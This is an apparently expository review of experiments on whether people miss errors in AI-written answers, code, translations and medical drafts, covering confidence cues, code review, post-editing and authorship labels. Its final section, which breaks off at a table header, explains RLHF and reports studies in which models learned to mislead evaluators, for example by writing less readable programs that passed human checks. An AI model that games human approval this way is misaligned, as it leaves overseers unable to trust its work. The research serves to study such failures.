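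That may be due more to the task than to tone. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. When people without the relevant knowledge overruled the AI, their replacements were right 33% of the time, while the AI's original answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. A reviewer's job is easier in this respect, because it is often enough to flag a claim and ask the author to check it.

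### When no tone sounds like confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people treat an answer with no words of confidence or doubt much like a confident one. They showed 25 people questions about the capitals of little-known countries, with only the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". People chose to rely on the AI nearly 90% of the time both when it sounded certain and when it made a plain statement. When it expressed doubt, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time.

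This result measures reliance rather than errors caught, because participants never saw an answer they could have judged. There were few of them, and they had no relevant knowledge, so they could only go by tone. Still, the result matters because models often state answers plainly. In 2023, when the researchers put exam questions to nine models without asking for a level of certainty, only 5% of the answers contained any words of confidence or doubt. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also reports that AI answers lacked words such as "might" and "possibly" by default. Training on human approval may be part of the reason, as a later section discusses.

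When Zhou and colleagues asked the models to express their certainty, 68% of the hedged answers were wrong. Confidently worded answers were more reliable, but 47% of them were still wrong.

The researchers then tested how an AI's misplaced confidence affects people over time. New groups of 25 people answered 50 questions with the AI's help and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. In one group, the AI was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 questions, and after that its tone matched its accuracy. In the later rounds, this group still scored lower than the group whose AI's tone had matched its accuracy from the start. A few confident mistakes seem to have made people worse at using the AI's tone, even after that tone became reliable.

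### How far tone can guide a reviewer

Tone would be a useful guide for readers if confident wording usually went with correct claims. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) measured how closely an AI's tone matches its certainty. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to judge whether political statements were true, explain why, and score its uncertainty. They then adjusted the uncertainty scores to fit how often the model was right. A second model, trained on human ratings, scored how assertive each explanation sounded.

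The correlation between a model's certainty and the tone of its explanation was 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. So a confident tone was only weak evidence that the model was certain.

The researchers also had 467 Americans rate how assertive some explanations sounded. People's ratings broadly agreed with the software's (a correlation of 0.59), but the software's scores had almost no relationship with the AI's certainty (0.05). The second figure overstates the problem because the researchers had rewritten each explanation into a more assertive version and a less assertive one, which was bound to weaken any link between tone and certainty. Among explanations in the middle range of assertiveness, the correlation with certainty was 0.14, still very weak.

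*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) compared the tone of AI models' answers with their correctness. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for the others, so a hedge was a useful warning. But about three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge. Tone distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.56, about as poor as people's judgements in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments.

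These percentages imply that about 44 of every 100 answers were wrong. About 17 of the 100 contained a hedge, and 11 of those were wrong. The other 33 errors were among the 83 answers with no hedge, so a reviewer who checked only the hedged answers would find at most a quarter of the errors.

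## Does tidy code hide bugs?

Code is easier to check than a claim about the capital of Vanuatu, because a patient reader can often work out what a program will do from its text. Software teams depend on this in code review. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits the edits as a pull request, and a colleague reads them, comments, and either approves them or asks for another version.

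Reviewers look at both style and behaviour. Style, the surface polish of code, covers names, layout and comments (notes for human readers that the computer ignores). Behaviour is what the program does when it runs.

For an experiment in *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) wrote a neat, clearly explained function that calculates a shop's discounts. Its comment says that customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gives the discount only to levels above 2, so customers at level 2 wrongly pay full price.

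Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 problems that reviewers had found in nine industrial and 23 student code reviews. Three-quarters of the problems concerned how easy the code was to understand and modify, and had no visible effect on how the software worked. Reviewers may notice such problems more readily than bugs, or code may contain more of them. The study can't show which, because it includes only the problems that reviewers found.

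### Readability, trust and time

In experiments where professional programmers decided whether to reuse someone else's code, they gave up sooner on code that was hard to read. But they spent longer on badly organised code, found that it worked, and ended up trusting it.

In the second result, reviewers checked rough work more closely, but the experiments measured trust and time, not bugs found. Extra time is also hard to interpret. *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort* reports an eye-tracking experiment in which programmers assessed a Java file. Their eyes paused on the code more often when researchers had degraded its readability, its organisation or the reputation of its source. That may only mean that the code was harder to read, as with the maths problems in a hard font.

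Comments seem to matter less for trust. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, 51 programmers with at least three years' experience assessed repairs to code, some with comments at the top and some without. The comments did not significantly affect how much the programmers trusted the repairs.

### Bugs found in tidy and messy code

In *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, Albayrak and Davenport (2010) planted six bugs in a Java program of about 100 lines and made four versions that differed only in style. Each of 88 first-year computing students inspected one version with a checklist, and the researchers counted the bugs they found.

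| Version | Planted style flaws | Bugs found, of 6 | Detection rate | False alarms per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | none | 2.22 | 37% | 5.6 |
| Bad names | 10 | 2.32 | 39% | 4.7 |
| Bad indentation | 10 | 1.79 | 30% | 4.7 |
| Both | 6 in names, 4 in indentation | 1.63 | 27% | 7.0 |

Students who saw badly indented code found 25% fewer bugs than the others (p = .042). Bad names made no significant difference, so neither kind of untidiness made these students more careful.

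Indentation probably matters because it shows which lines depend on which conditions, so getting it wrong makes the logic harder to follow. The checklist told students to record style flaws as well as bugs, so the flaws could also have used up attention they needed for the bugs, as an earlier section suggested. But the version with ten bad names gave them as much to record as the version with ten indentation flaws, and they found as many bugs in it as in the clean version.

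The students also raised the most false alarms on the version with both kinds of flaw, where they found the fewest bugs. This suggests that they became worse at telling bugs from sound code, not just more or less willing to report bugs. But false alarms didn't rise steadily with the number of kinds of flaw, since the clean version drew more than either version with a single kind.

The experiment was small, and none of the students had inspected code before. The result is only just statistically significant, and when Albayrak and Davenport divided bugs found by time spent, the differences between versions were no longer significant. They also didn't assign students to versions entirely at random.

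The result for names has some support. In four experiments with 100 participants in total, Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017, *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*) gave some people code with abbreviated names and others code with full words. Both groups fixed faults equally well and with similar effort. Fixing a fault is a different task from noticing one, but a programmer who can't follow the code will struggle with both.

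### The position of a file

Fregnan and colleagues provide a better model for testing whether a surface feature hides bugs. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a change to five short files as they normally would, without telling them it contained two planted bugs. One was the discount error. The other was in a list of shipping costs by country. Each entry should end with an instruction to stop, but the UK entry didn't, so the program ran on into the next entry and doubled the cost.

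One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw the reverse. Review tools list files alphabetically, so the researchers changed the order by renaming the files. They did not change the code.

| Bug | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount error | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing stop instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

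Moving the discount file to the end cut the share of reviewers who found its bug from 61% to 36%. Fregnan and colleagues report the same drop as 64% lower odds. The drop for the shipping bug was smaller and could be due to chance. The study had so few reviewers that the difference between the two drops could also be due to chance.

The missing stop instruction may be easier to catch late in a review because it breaks a visible pattern, whereas finding the discount error means comparing the code with its comment. Reviewers also kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Yet about three-quarters of participants said position had not affected whether they found each bug.

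A file's position affected what reviewers found even though it is unrelated to whether the code is correct, so style could plausibly do the same. Researchers could test this by keeping the files in one order and giving half the reviewers messily formatted code. They should also count false alarms, which Fregnan and colleagues don't report.

The effect of position looks much weaker in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests from 182 open-source projects and checked whether each file later needed a bug fix. The share of files that did rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Later fixes are a loose measure of missed bugs, as the high starting figure suggests, because a fix may concern a bug introduced after the review. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, and those had more later bug fixes in any case.

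The same researchers found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need fixing later. This may be because difficult files get more comments. Even so, a long list of comments is poor evidence that reviewers have found the bugs, especially if most are about style.

### Labels that name a human or a machine

If reviewers trust neat code partly because they imagine a careful programmer wrote it, telling them that a machine wrote it might change how they check it. Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*. Students in a brain scanner had 25 seconds to accept or reject each of 60 real code changes, which averaged about nine lines. Each change appeared with a photograph of a man or a woman, or with a computer avatar that stood for an automatic repair tool. Half the students saw the same code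 with the labels swapped.

Students accepted 84.4% of the changes labelled as a woman's, 79.7% of those labelled as a man's and 78.0% of those labelled as a machine's. The differences are significant overall, but mostly because of the high figure for women. With about 570 decisions per label, the 1.7-point gap between the man and machine labels could easily be chance. Students spent the same time, 21.7 seconds, on changes with either of those two labels. We can't tell from this experiment whether students caught fewer bugs under any label, because it measured acceptance and included no planted errors.

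In a survey afterwards, the students admitted a bias against machines, though the machine label had barely affected their decisions. In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, programmers trusted repairs more when they thought a person had made them. But in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, an eye-tracking study by Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020), participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automatic repair tool. They also reviewed code differently depending on who had supposedly written it.

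Those tools came before AI models that write whole programs. In the largest recent experiment on labels, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 people to review a change and accept or reject a suggested revision included in it. The revision was sometimes wrong, and a label attributed it to a human or an AI. The label made no significant difference to how often people accepted wrong revisions or rejected right ones. They accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex.

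A label saying that code is AI-written may have more effect when people have to work on the code. In a 2024 eye-tracking study by Tang and colleagues, 28 developers checked and repaired AI-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that those who knew an AI had written it put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that developers in the study were unreliable at recognising AI-written code without help, so the label gave them information they could not reliably get from the code's appearance.

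Reviewers report being much more cautious about AI code than participants were in Singh and colleagues' experiment. *Plausible Is Not Enough* reports a survey of 239 practitioners, who each answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. About 65% said they began with less trust in the AI-written ones, and 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts at the end of the review, compared with 19% for a human-written change. These are self-reports, and the survey didn't test anyone's ability to find bugs.

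Records from real projects don't clearly confirm this caution. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that projects merged pull requests written by AI agents several times faster than human-written ones, and with less discussion. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had received no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen towards the figure of about 14% for human-written ones.

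In 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, only the developer who had set the agent to work examined the code. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code depends on whether we count that developer as a reviewer or as the author. Either way, these figures don't measure how many bugs got through.

### How AI code differs from human code

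AI code looks different from human code in ways that affect what reviewers notice. Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) compared more than 500,000 Python and Java samples in *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*. They gave three AI models the written description of each human function and asked for a new version. The AI functions were shorter, simpler and more repetitive.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), the same researchers extended the comparison to 787,562 functions and added the language C. The AI versions had about half as many lines and half the cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a function. A function with no decisions scores 1, and each "if" adds 1. The AI code was also so regular in style that a statistical analysis could separate it from human code, although the developers in Tang's study had trouble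 doing so by eye.

The researchers looked for defects with static analysis tools, which scan code for suspicious patterns without running it. Human code had more of the problems that build up in old, much-revised software, such as tangled control flow and badly handled errors. AI code had more unused variables and leftover debugging lines. In Python and Java, it also had more security weaknesses, and more severe ones, including passwords written into the code and openings for an attacker to run commands. In C, human code had more of the most severe weaknesses because human programmers made more dangerous mistakes in handling memory.

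Static analysis can't check whether a function does what its author intended, so these figures cover only some of the bugs a reviewer should find. The three model families are also no longer the newest. Improta and colleagues tested a later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks they chose because earlier models did badly on them. The tools found defects in about two-thirds of its answers and security problems in about a third. Rates on ordinary tasks would presumably be lower.

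### Short functions with missing checks

Reviewers have good reason to slow down at a long function with many branches, because there is more in it to get wrong. That habit is less useful with AI code, where few functions look complicated enough to stand out. Some bugs even make a function simpler. In this invented example, a user asks a program to delete a file:

```
def delete_file(path, user):
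    os.remove(path)
```

```
def delete_file(path, user):
    if not owns(user, path):
        raise PermissionError
    os.remove(path)
```

The first version lets anyone delete anyone else's file, while the second refuses if the file belongs to somebody else. The first is also half as long and has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 instead of 2, so a reviewer who uses complexity as a warning sign would spend less time on it. A static analysis tool might point out that the first version never uses the "user" it receives. That input is unused because the ownership check is missing, but unused inputs are among the most common complaints about AI code, and it is easy to dismiss them as untidiness.

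Improta and colleagues also report that complexity measures added little information after controlling for size, so complicated functions may have been a warning sign mainly because they were long. If AI-written functions are nearly all short, reviewers lose much of that warning.

This argument is based on how the code looks, since nobody reviewed the code in either comparison. Singh and colleagues' experiment is partial evidence against the argument, because participants accepted fewer wrong revisions in simple code. The simplicity of AI code should therefore help a reviewer who reads it closely. The risk of missing an error is greater when necessary code is absent, because a reviewer can follow every line of the first function above and still not ask who is allowed to delete the file.

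### When tidy code makes bugs easier to find

A tidy layout can help reviewers in a way that clean prose seldom does. Good indentation shows the order in which a program makes its decisions, and a regular layout can expose a line that breaks the pattern, as with the UK entry in the list of shipping costs. Correct spelling in the ward report doesn't make the wrong percentage easier to see. A later section describes AI models that learned to write less readable programs, which fooled more of their evaluators.

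There is little direct evidence that tidiness helps. Singh and colleagues varied the complexity of the program's logic, not its surface, so their result supports simple code more than tidy code. The main test of style alone is Albayrak and Davenport's study of 88 students. Still, their result goes against the idea that tidy code hides bugs, and neither they nor Scanniello and colleagues found that people did better with the messier version.

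The experiments on trust are compatible with this. Programmers who trust readable code may check it less, while those who check it find the logic easier to follow. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the reviewer intends to trace what the code does or only to form an impression of it. Albayrak and Davenport's students had a checklist and knew they were looking for bugs, so they were likely to benefit from tidy code, but a busy reviewer glancing through a pull request might not.

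A comment can help reviewers find a bug or mislead them, depending on whether it states the intended rule correctly. The comment on the discount function exposed the bug because it stated the shop's rule correctly, so reviewers could compare the code with it. Similarly, an exact description of the piece helped people spot wrong moves in the puzzle experiment. But if an AI model misunderstood the rule and wrote both the code and the comment, the comment would say that only levels 3 and 4 get the discount, and it would match the code. A reviewer could then find the error only by knowing the rule from somewhere else.

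## Do people miss more errors in AI-written drafts than in human-written ones?

Programmers can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but readers have to find the errors in a news story, a translation or a doctor's letter themselves. They might miss more errors in AI-written text because it reads more smoothly, or because AI models make errors that are harder to see. Readers who know or suspect that AI wrote the text might also check it differently.

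Few experiments measure how many errors people miss in both kinds of text, and their results disagree.

### False claims by people and by AI models

Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023), in *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, asked 697 people to judge whether tweets about topics such as vaccines, climate change and evolution were true. The 220 tweets included equal numbers of true and false ones by Twitter users and by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. In the table, a false alarm means calling a true tweet false. The values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (lower when people call tweets false more readily) are rough because they come from group averages.

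| Author of the tweets | False tweets caught | True tweets rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter users | 92% | 28% | 1.99 | −0.41 |
| GPT-3 | 89% | 16% | 2.22 | −0.12 |

People missed 11% of GPT-3's false tweets and 8% of the human ones, a small but statistically significant difference. This isn't enough to show that AI text hides errors, because people also rejected far fewer of GPT-3's true tweets. They called about 53% of GPT-3's tweets false, compared with about 60% of the human ones, so they were more inclined to believe GPT-3. They were no worse at telling true tweets from false ones when GPT-3 had written them, and perhaps slightly better.

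Spitale and colleagues suggest that GPT-3's tweets were easier to read. People judged them in about 20 seconds, compared with 26 for human-written tweets, although they were no shorter. People also believed GPT-3's tweets more, whether true or false, as we would expect if they take ease of reading as a sign of truth. However, GPT-3 wrote new tweets instead of rewording the human ones, so the two sets made different claims. The true tweets written by humans may also have been harder to judge for other reasons, such as missing context.

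Beliefs about who wrote the tweets probably explain little of the difference. People thought a human had written 63% of the tweets, whether the actual author was a person or GPT-3.

Chen and Shu (2023), in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, came closer to holding the errors fixed. They had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) produce new versions of false news written by people, taken from a collection based on the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Ten crowdworkers labelled each item "factual" or "nonfactual" just by reading it. The table also includes news that ChatGPT made up from scratch.

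| Source of the false item | Share the crowdworkers caught |
|---|---|
| A person | 40.7% |
| ChatGPT, paraphrasing the person's text | 38.4% |
| ChatGPT, rewriting it to be more convincing | 24.2% |
| ChatGPT, writing a story from its opening sentences | 21.4% |
| ChatGPT, inventing a news item | 9.6% |

When ChatGPT only paraphrased the human text, the crowdworkers caught nearly as many false items as in the original, and the 2.3-point gap could easily be chance. They caught far fewer when the researchers told ChatGPT to make the text more convincing, in a "serious, calm and informative" style. Nine of the ten crowdworkers did worse on these items than on the human ones. The style seems to have mattered more than whether an AI wrote the text. That agrees with the Hosking team's experiment, where the crowd marked the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts.

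The rewriting may have changed more than the style. Chen and Shu compared the meanings of the texts with software that places similar texts close together, and the human and AI versions largely overlapped. But this check would not detect whether ChatGPT had dropped a single absurd detail that revealed a story was false. The stories ChatGPT wrote from opening sentences are an even weaker test of style, because it had to make up the rest.

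The crowdworkers saw no true news, so we don't know how often they would have rejected it. The calm style may have made them believe everything more readily, as people did with GPT-3's tweets. Each crowdworker also judged about 650 items, which could have made them careless. But tiredness can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and Shu tested GPT-4 on the PolitiFact material too, and it caught 49% of the human-written items, 42% of the paraphrases and 35% of the convincing rewrites.

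### Errors with no outward sign

Chen and Shu simply asked ChatGPT for a piece of news, and it supplied false names, dates, numbers and quotations. The crowdworkers missed about 90% of these invented news items. Readers can't tell from the text alone that a plausible name is made up. A person who invented news the same way would probably fool most readers too, so this result has more to do with the kind of error than with the prose around it.

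Programmers have better ways to check an answer, and they still miss errors. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) studied ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. The figures here come from the version published in 2024. Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, had 20 minutes to compare pairs of answers, one by ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and one by a person. They could search the web and run the code, but they could not look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. They averaged about five questions each.

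The programmers failed to recognise ChatGPT's wrong answers 39% of the time. They preferred its answer to the human one 35% of the time, and 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers in the study (63%) were wrong, so the programmers were no more likely to prefer ChatGPT's answer when it was right.

Kabir and colleagues give no figure for the human answers to compare with the 39%, so we can't tell whether the programmers would have missed fewer errors in those, though people often quote the 39% as evidence that AI answers hide their errors. Overall, the programmers did notice that ChatGPT was less reliable, rating its answers 3.21 out of 5 for correctness and the human answers 4.41.

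When the researchers asked participants about the errors they had missed, seven of the twelve said that ChatGPT's thorough, easy-to-read explanations had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between knowing a topic and catching the errors. With so few participants, the researchers could easily have missed a real link.

Kabir and colleagues also checked 517 ChatGPT answers themselves and found errors in 52%. Only 2% of the errors in the code were syntax errors, which are like grammar mistakes and usually stop a program from running. Wrong logic accounted for 48%, and 39% came from using a wrong or nonexistent function or library. A programmer who checked only the syntax would miss almost all of these errors.

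ChatGPT's prose was also smoother. In 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 54% fewer informal words than people, and 10% fewer tentative ones such as "perhaps". Its answers combined a more formal tone with errors that don't show on the surface, so we can't tell from the 39% figure which of the two misled the programmers. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5, but a reader still can't see from the wording whether a function exists.

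### Errors in machine translation

Translators were correcting machine drafts long before ChatGPT. They call this post-editing, and correcting a human draft revision. Translation is a good subject for counting missed errors because experts can compare every sentence with the original. Researchers also distinguish how well a translation reads (fluency) from whether it keeps the original's meaning (adequacy).

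In 2016, Google replaced its phrase-by-phrase translation system with a neural one that produced much more natural sentences. Yamada had run an experiment with the old system in 2014 and repeated it with the new one in *The impact of Google Neural Machine Translation on Post-editing by student translators* (2019). In both experiments, Japanese students taking a translation course corrected Google's translation of the same 486-word English text about Steve Jobs.

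| Measure | Older system | Neural system |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 43 | 28 |
| Major errors in Google's draft | 31 | 10 |
| Major errors corrected, on average | 24.1 (78%) | 6.8 (68%) |
| Major errors left, on average | 6.9 | 3.2 |

The students corrected a smaller share of the errors in the smoother, neural draft than in the other draft. But the translations they produced from it had fewer than half as many major errors, because the neural system had made fewer to begin with. A manager who wants an accurate translation should therefore prefer the neural draft.

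Yamada suggests that the neural system's errors were harder to correct because they resembled human ones. The better system may also have stopped making obvious errors, so mostly difficult ones remained. In that case the students would have caught a smaller share even if they had read just as carefully. Yamada also tested different students three years apart, so the groups may not have been equally skilled.

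Readers who don't know the original language have little besides fluency to judge by. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (*Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, 2025) tested 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington. Visitors read short Spanish messages with English translations, judged each translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, and the correct picture showed the letters and signs on a floor. The faulty translation began "Write letters and signs", which matched the other picture, of handwritten sticky notes.

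Visitors with some Spanish noticed clumsy English but not changes in meaning, while those with good Spanish noticed both. Those with no Spanish noticed neither, though there were only 63 of them. People without good Spanish also chose the wrong picture more often when the translation was misleading. Xiao and colleagues think these visitors relied on translations more because they couldn't check them than because they believed them.

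People may also care less about an error in meaning than about clumsy wording, even once they learn of the error. In *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), 89 people rated their trust in a translation system as they read several of its translations. After each one, they saw a human translation of the same passage, so they could discover any mistakes. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, a clumsy translation that kept the meaning lowered their trust much more than a fluent one that changed it.

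These studies show that readers are more sensitive to bad English than to a wrong meaning. They don't show that readers miss more errors in machine translations than in human ones, because a human translator can also write a smooth sentence that gets the original wrong.

### Machine and human translations with equal numbers of errors

Li and Daems (2025), in *Does the perceived source of a translation*, compared machine and human translations directly. They used two Chinese passages, one news and one literary. DeepL, a machine translation service, translated each passage into English, and so did an undergraduate working without online help. They chose and adjusted the machine versions so that every translation had eight errors of the same total severity. Sixteen student translators then corrected one human and one machine translation each, without knowing which was which.

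The researchers scored each student on the share of errors corrected, giving serious errors more weight and subtracting any new errors the student introduced. On the literary passage, students averaged 0.30 with the machine translation and 0.01 with the human one. On the news passage, they averaged 0.21 with the machine translation and 0.12 with the human one, a difference that could be due to chance. The students' higher scores with the machine drafts are the opposite of what people would expect if they fear that reviewers miss more errors in AI text.

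Each version had the same number of errors, but the mix of types differed. The machine version of the literary passage had twice as many errors of meaning as the human version, and Li and Daems think such errors are easier to spot. The machine draft was also no more polished than the human one, and students complained of awkward, overly literal phrases, such as looking at calendars "that can be torn off one by one". The awkward wording may have led them to look more closely at the passages that contained errors.

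The human draft also had a surface flaw, the misspelling "calender" for "calendar", and only one of the eight students who read it pointed this out. Those eight students also introduced new errors, which helped bring their average score down almost to zero. The experiment was small, with one short passage of each type, so the result may depend on those texts. Li and Daems also cite a study by Robert, Schrijver and Ureel in which translation trainees did worse at post-editing than at revision.

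*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) suggests that editors might catch more errors in machine translations because odd phrasing makes nearby errors stand out, while the familiar phrasing of human translations leads them to overlook errors. Nobody tested this directly, but it fits Li and Daems's results and Yamada's. If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear as machine text comes to read like human text, and editors of current AI drafts may already have lost it.

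Other studies count the errors people miss in machine translations, without comparing them with human ones. Volkart, Girletti and colleagues found that translation students corrected half of the errors on average, whether they read the original sentence or its translation first. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators left 131 of 358 wrong passages untouched (37%), while specialists in language software left 68 of 353 (19%). The difference was not statistically significant. The specialists also changed more passages that were already correct, 132 compared with 75, so they may have been more inclined to make changes.

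People also miss many errors in human-written work. The peer reviewers described earlier missed about 70% of the major errors that researchers had planted in human-written reports.

### Doctors who review AI drafts

Some hospitals have tried giving doctors AI-written drafts of replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* counts 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Reviewers often rated the AI replies as good as or better than clinicians' replies for information and clarity. In trials in clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

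Researchers in this field commonly measure how much of a draft the doctor changed and how long the message is, but neither measure shows which errors the doctor missed.

*A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged 20 replies, half by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They rated the AI replies higher for readability and empathy but not significantly higher for accuracy. This is mild evidence against a halo effect, in which text that is easier to read also seems more accurate. But we can't tell whether the professionals missed errors without knowing how many errors the replies contained.

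There is better evidence that doctors catch errors in automatic notes of their consultations. *For the record*, a review of such tools, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The review also warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, though a doctor who checks a note soon after the visit can at least compare it with memory. Without comparable figures for notes that doctors typed themselves, we can't tell whether doctors check AI notes more or less thoroughly than a colleague's.

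### Does an AI label make people check harder?

Label experiments can show whether beliefs about the author affect how people check a text. In *Do translator trainees trust machine translation?*, Scansani, Bernardini and colleagues (2019) gave 47 trainees a machine translation of two Italian course descriptions, telling 24 that a person had translated it and 23 that a machine had. About half of the 60 sentences needed correcting.

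| What the trainees believed | Edits to faulty sentences, per 100 words | Edits to correct sentences, per 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| A person translated the text | 25.4 | 7.3 |
| A machine translated the text | 23.6 | 9.0 |

The label made no significant difference to the number of edits or to the trainees' speed. If the small gaps in the table are real, the machine label led trainees to change correct sentences slightly more and faulty ones slightly less, the opposite of what better checking would produce. In one of the sentences where the groups differed most, 58% of those who believed in a human translator fixed both mistakes, compared with 35% of the others. The researchers picked this sentence because of the gap, and with so few people it could be chance.

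The faulty sentences contained slips such as a wrong technical term or a missing plural, but none had the wrong meaning. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a label would help people notice a serious mistranslation.

Li and Daems describe a 2020 experiment by Daems and Macken that supports the same conclusion more strongly. Daems and Macken asked professional translators to correct translations and misled some of them about whether a person or a machine had produced the text. The translators changed and improved machine translations the most when they thought a person had written them. Perhaps they expected less of a machine and settled for a text that was good enough.

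Li and Daems looked for a similar effect by asking their students to guess who had translated each text. Only one of the eight students took the machine version of the news passage for human work. That student scored 0.29 and those who recognised the machine version scored 0.20, but the comparison depends on a single person.

Guesses are also a poor substitute for labels, because people may base them on how good they think the text is. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) reports that readers could not reliably tell human translations of fiction from AI ones. But after reading both versions, they guessed that the one they preferred was the human one in 28 of 30 comparisons. Someone who notices errors in a text may conclude that a machine wrote it, so suspicion could look like the cause of careful reading when it is the result.

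Researchers can avoid these problems by choosing the labels themselves. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) did this with 556 people. It used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that retells a trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. Participants compared passages from the book's English translation with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles and chose the better match for each style. Thirteen AI models did the same task.

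| Labels on the two passages | People who chose GPT-4's passage | AI models that chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

The passages were the same in every condition, so swapping the true labels was enough to shift people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points. The human label also named Queneau, whose reputation may have added to the effect. Haverals and Martin found the same bias with plainer labels, but they tested those only on AI models.

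The experiment asked people to choose the better imitation of a style, which is a matter of taste, so there were no errors to catch. It shows that a label can change what people think of a text, but not whether a label makes them read more closely. Altay and Gilardi's headline experiment did include false claims, but there the AI label seems only to have made people more doubtful.

Together, the label experiments suggest that calling a text AI-written lowers people's opinion of it more reliably than it improves their checking. This is a problem for studies that compare AI and human drafts and tell reviewers which is which, because reviewers may mark the AI draft down for its label. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) addressed this by telling professional translators that every passage was machine-made, including the human ones, so any difference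 in the errors they flagged would come from the texts.

Suspecting that AI wrote a text also doesn't give a reader the knowledge to find its mistakes. The programmers in the Stack Overflow study identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, based on its formal language, structure, length and odd errors, but they still missed 39% of its wrong answers.

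## Does training AI on human approval make its errors harder to see?

Developers use people's judgements of AI answers to train their models. But people often mark down factual errors only lightly, and they notice fewer of them when the text sounds confident. A model trained on these judgements could learn to make errors that people miss.

### How the training works

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which has four steps:

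1. Developers train a model on examples of good answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same request and choose the better one, typically thousands of times.
3. Developers train a second model, called the reward model, to predict which answer people would choose. It stands in for human raters, who are too slow and expensive to judge every answer.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

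None of these steps measures whether an answer is correct, so the result depends on how closely approval follows correctness. Suppose raters compare two summaries of the ward data from the first section. One correctly gives the fall in waiting times as 20%, but in clumsy prose. The other wrongly gives it as 25%, in clean prose. Raters who don't check the arithmetic will mostly choose the second, which teaches the reward model to favour clean prose. Training makes whatever earned approval more common, including errors that raters overlooked, so a model can learn to make such errors without aiming to deceive anyone.

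### Before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) with two small, 7-billion-parameter models. One read passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about each, and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve programming puzzles.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained two reward models, one on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI models. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its puzzle. This imitated human checking, because evaluators in a pilot study had tried an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

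The researchers then had people judge work the models produced before and after this training. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

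| Task and source of the reward | False approval rate, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
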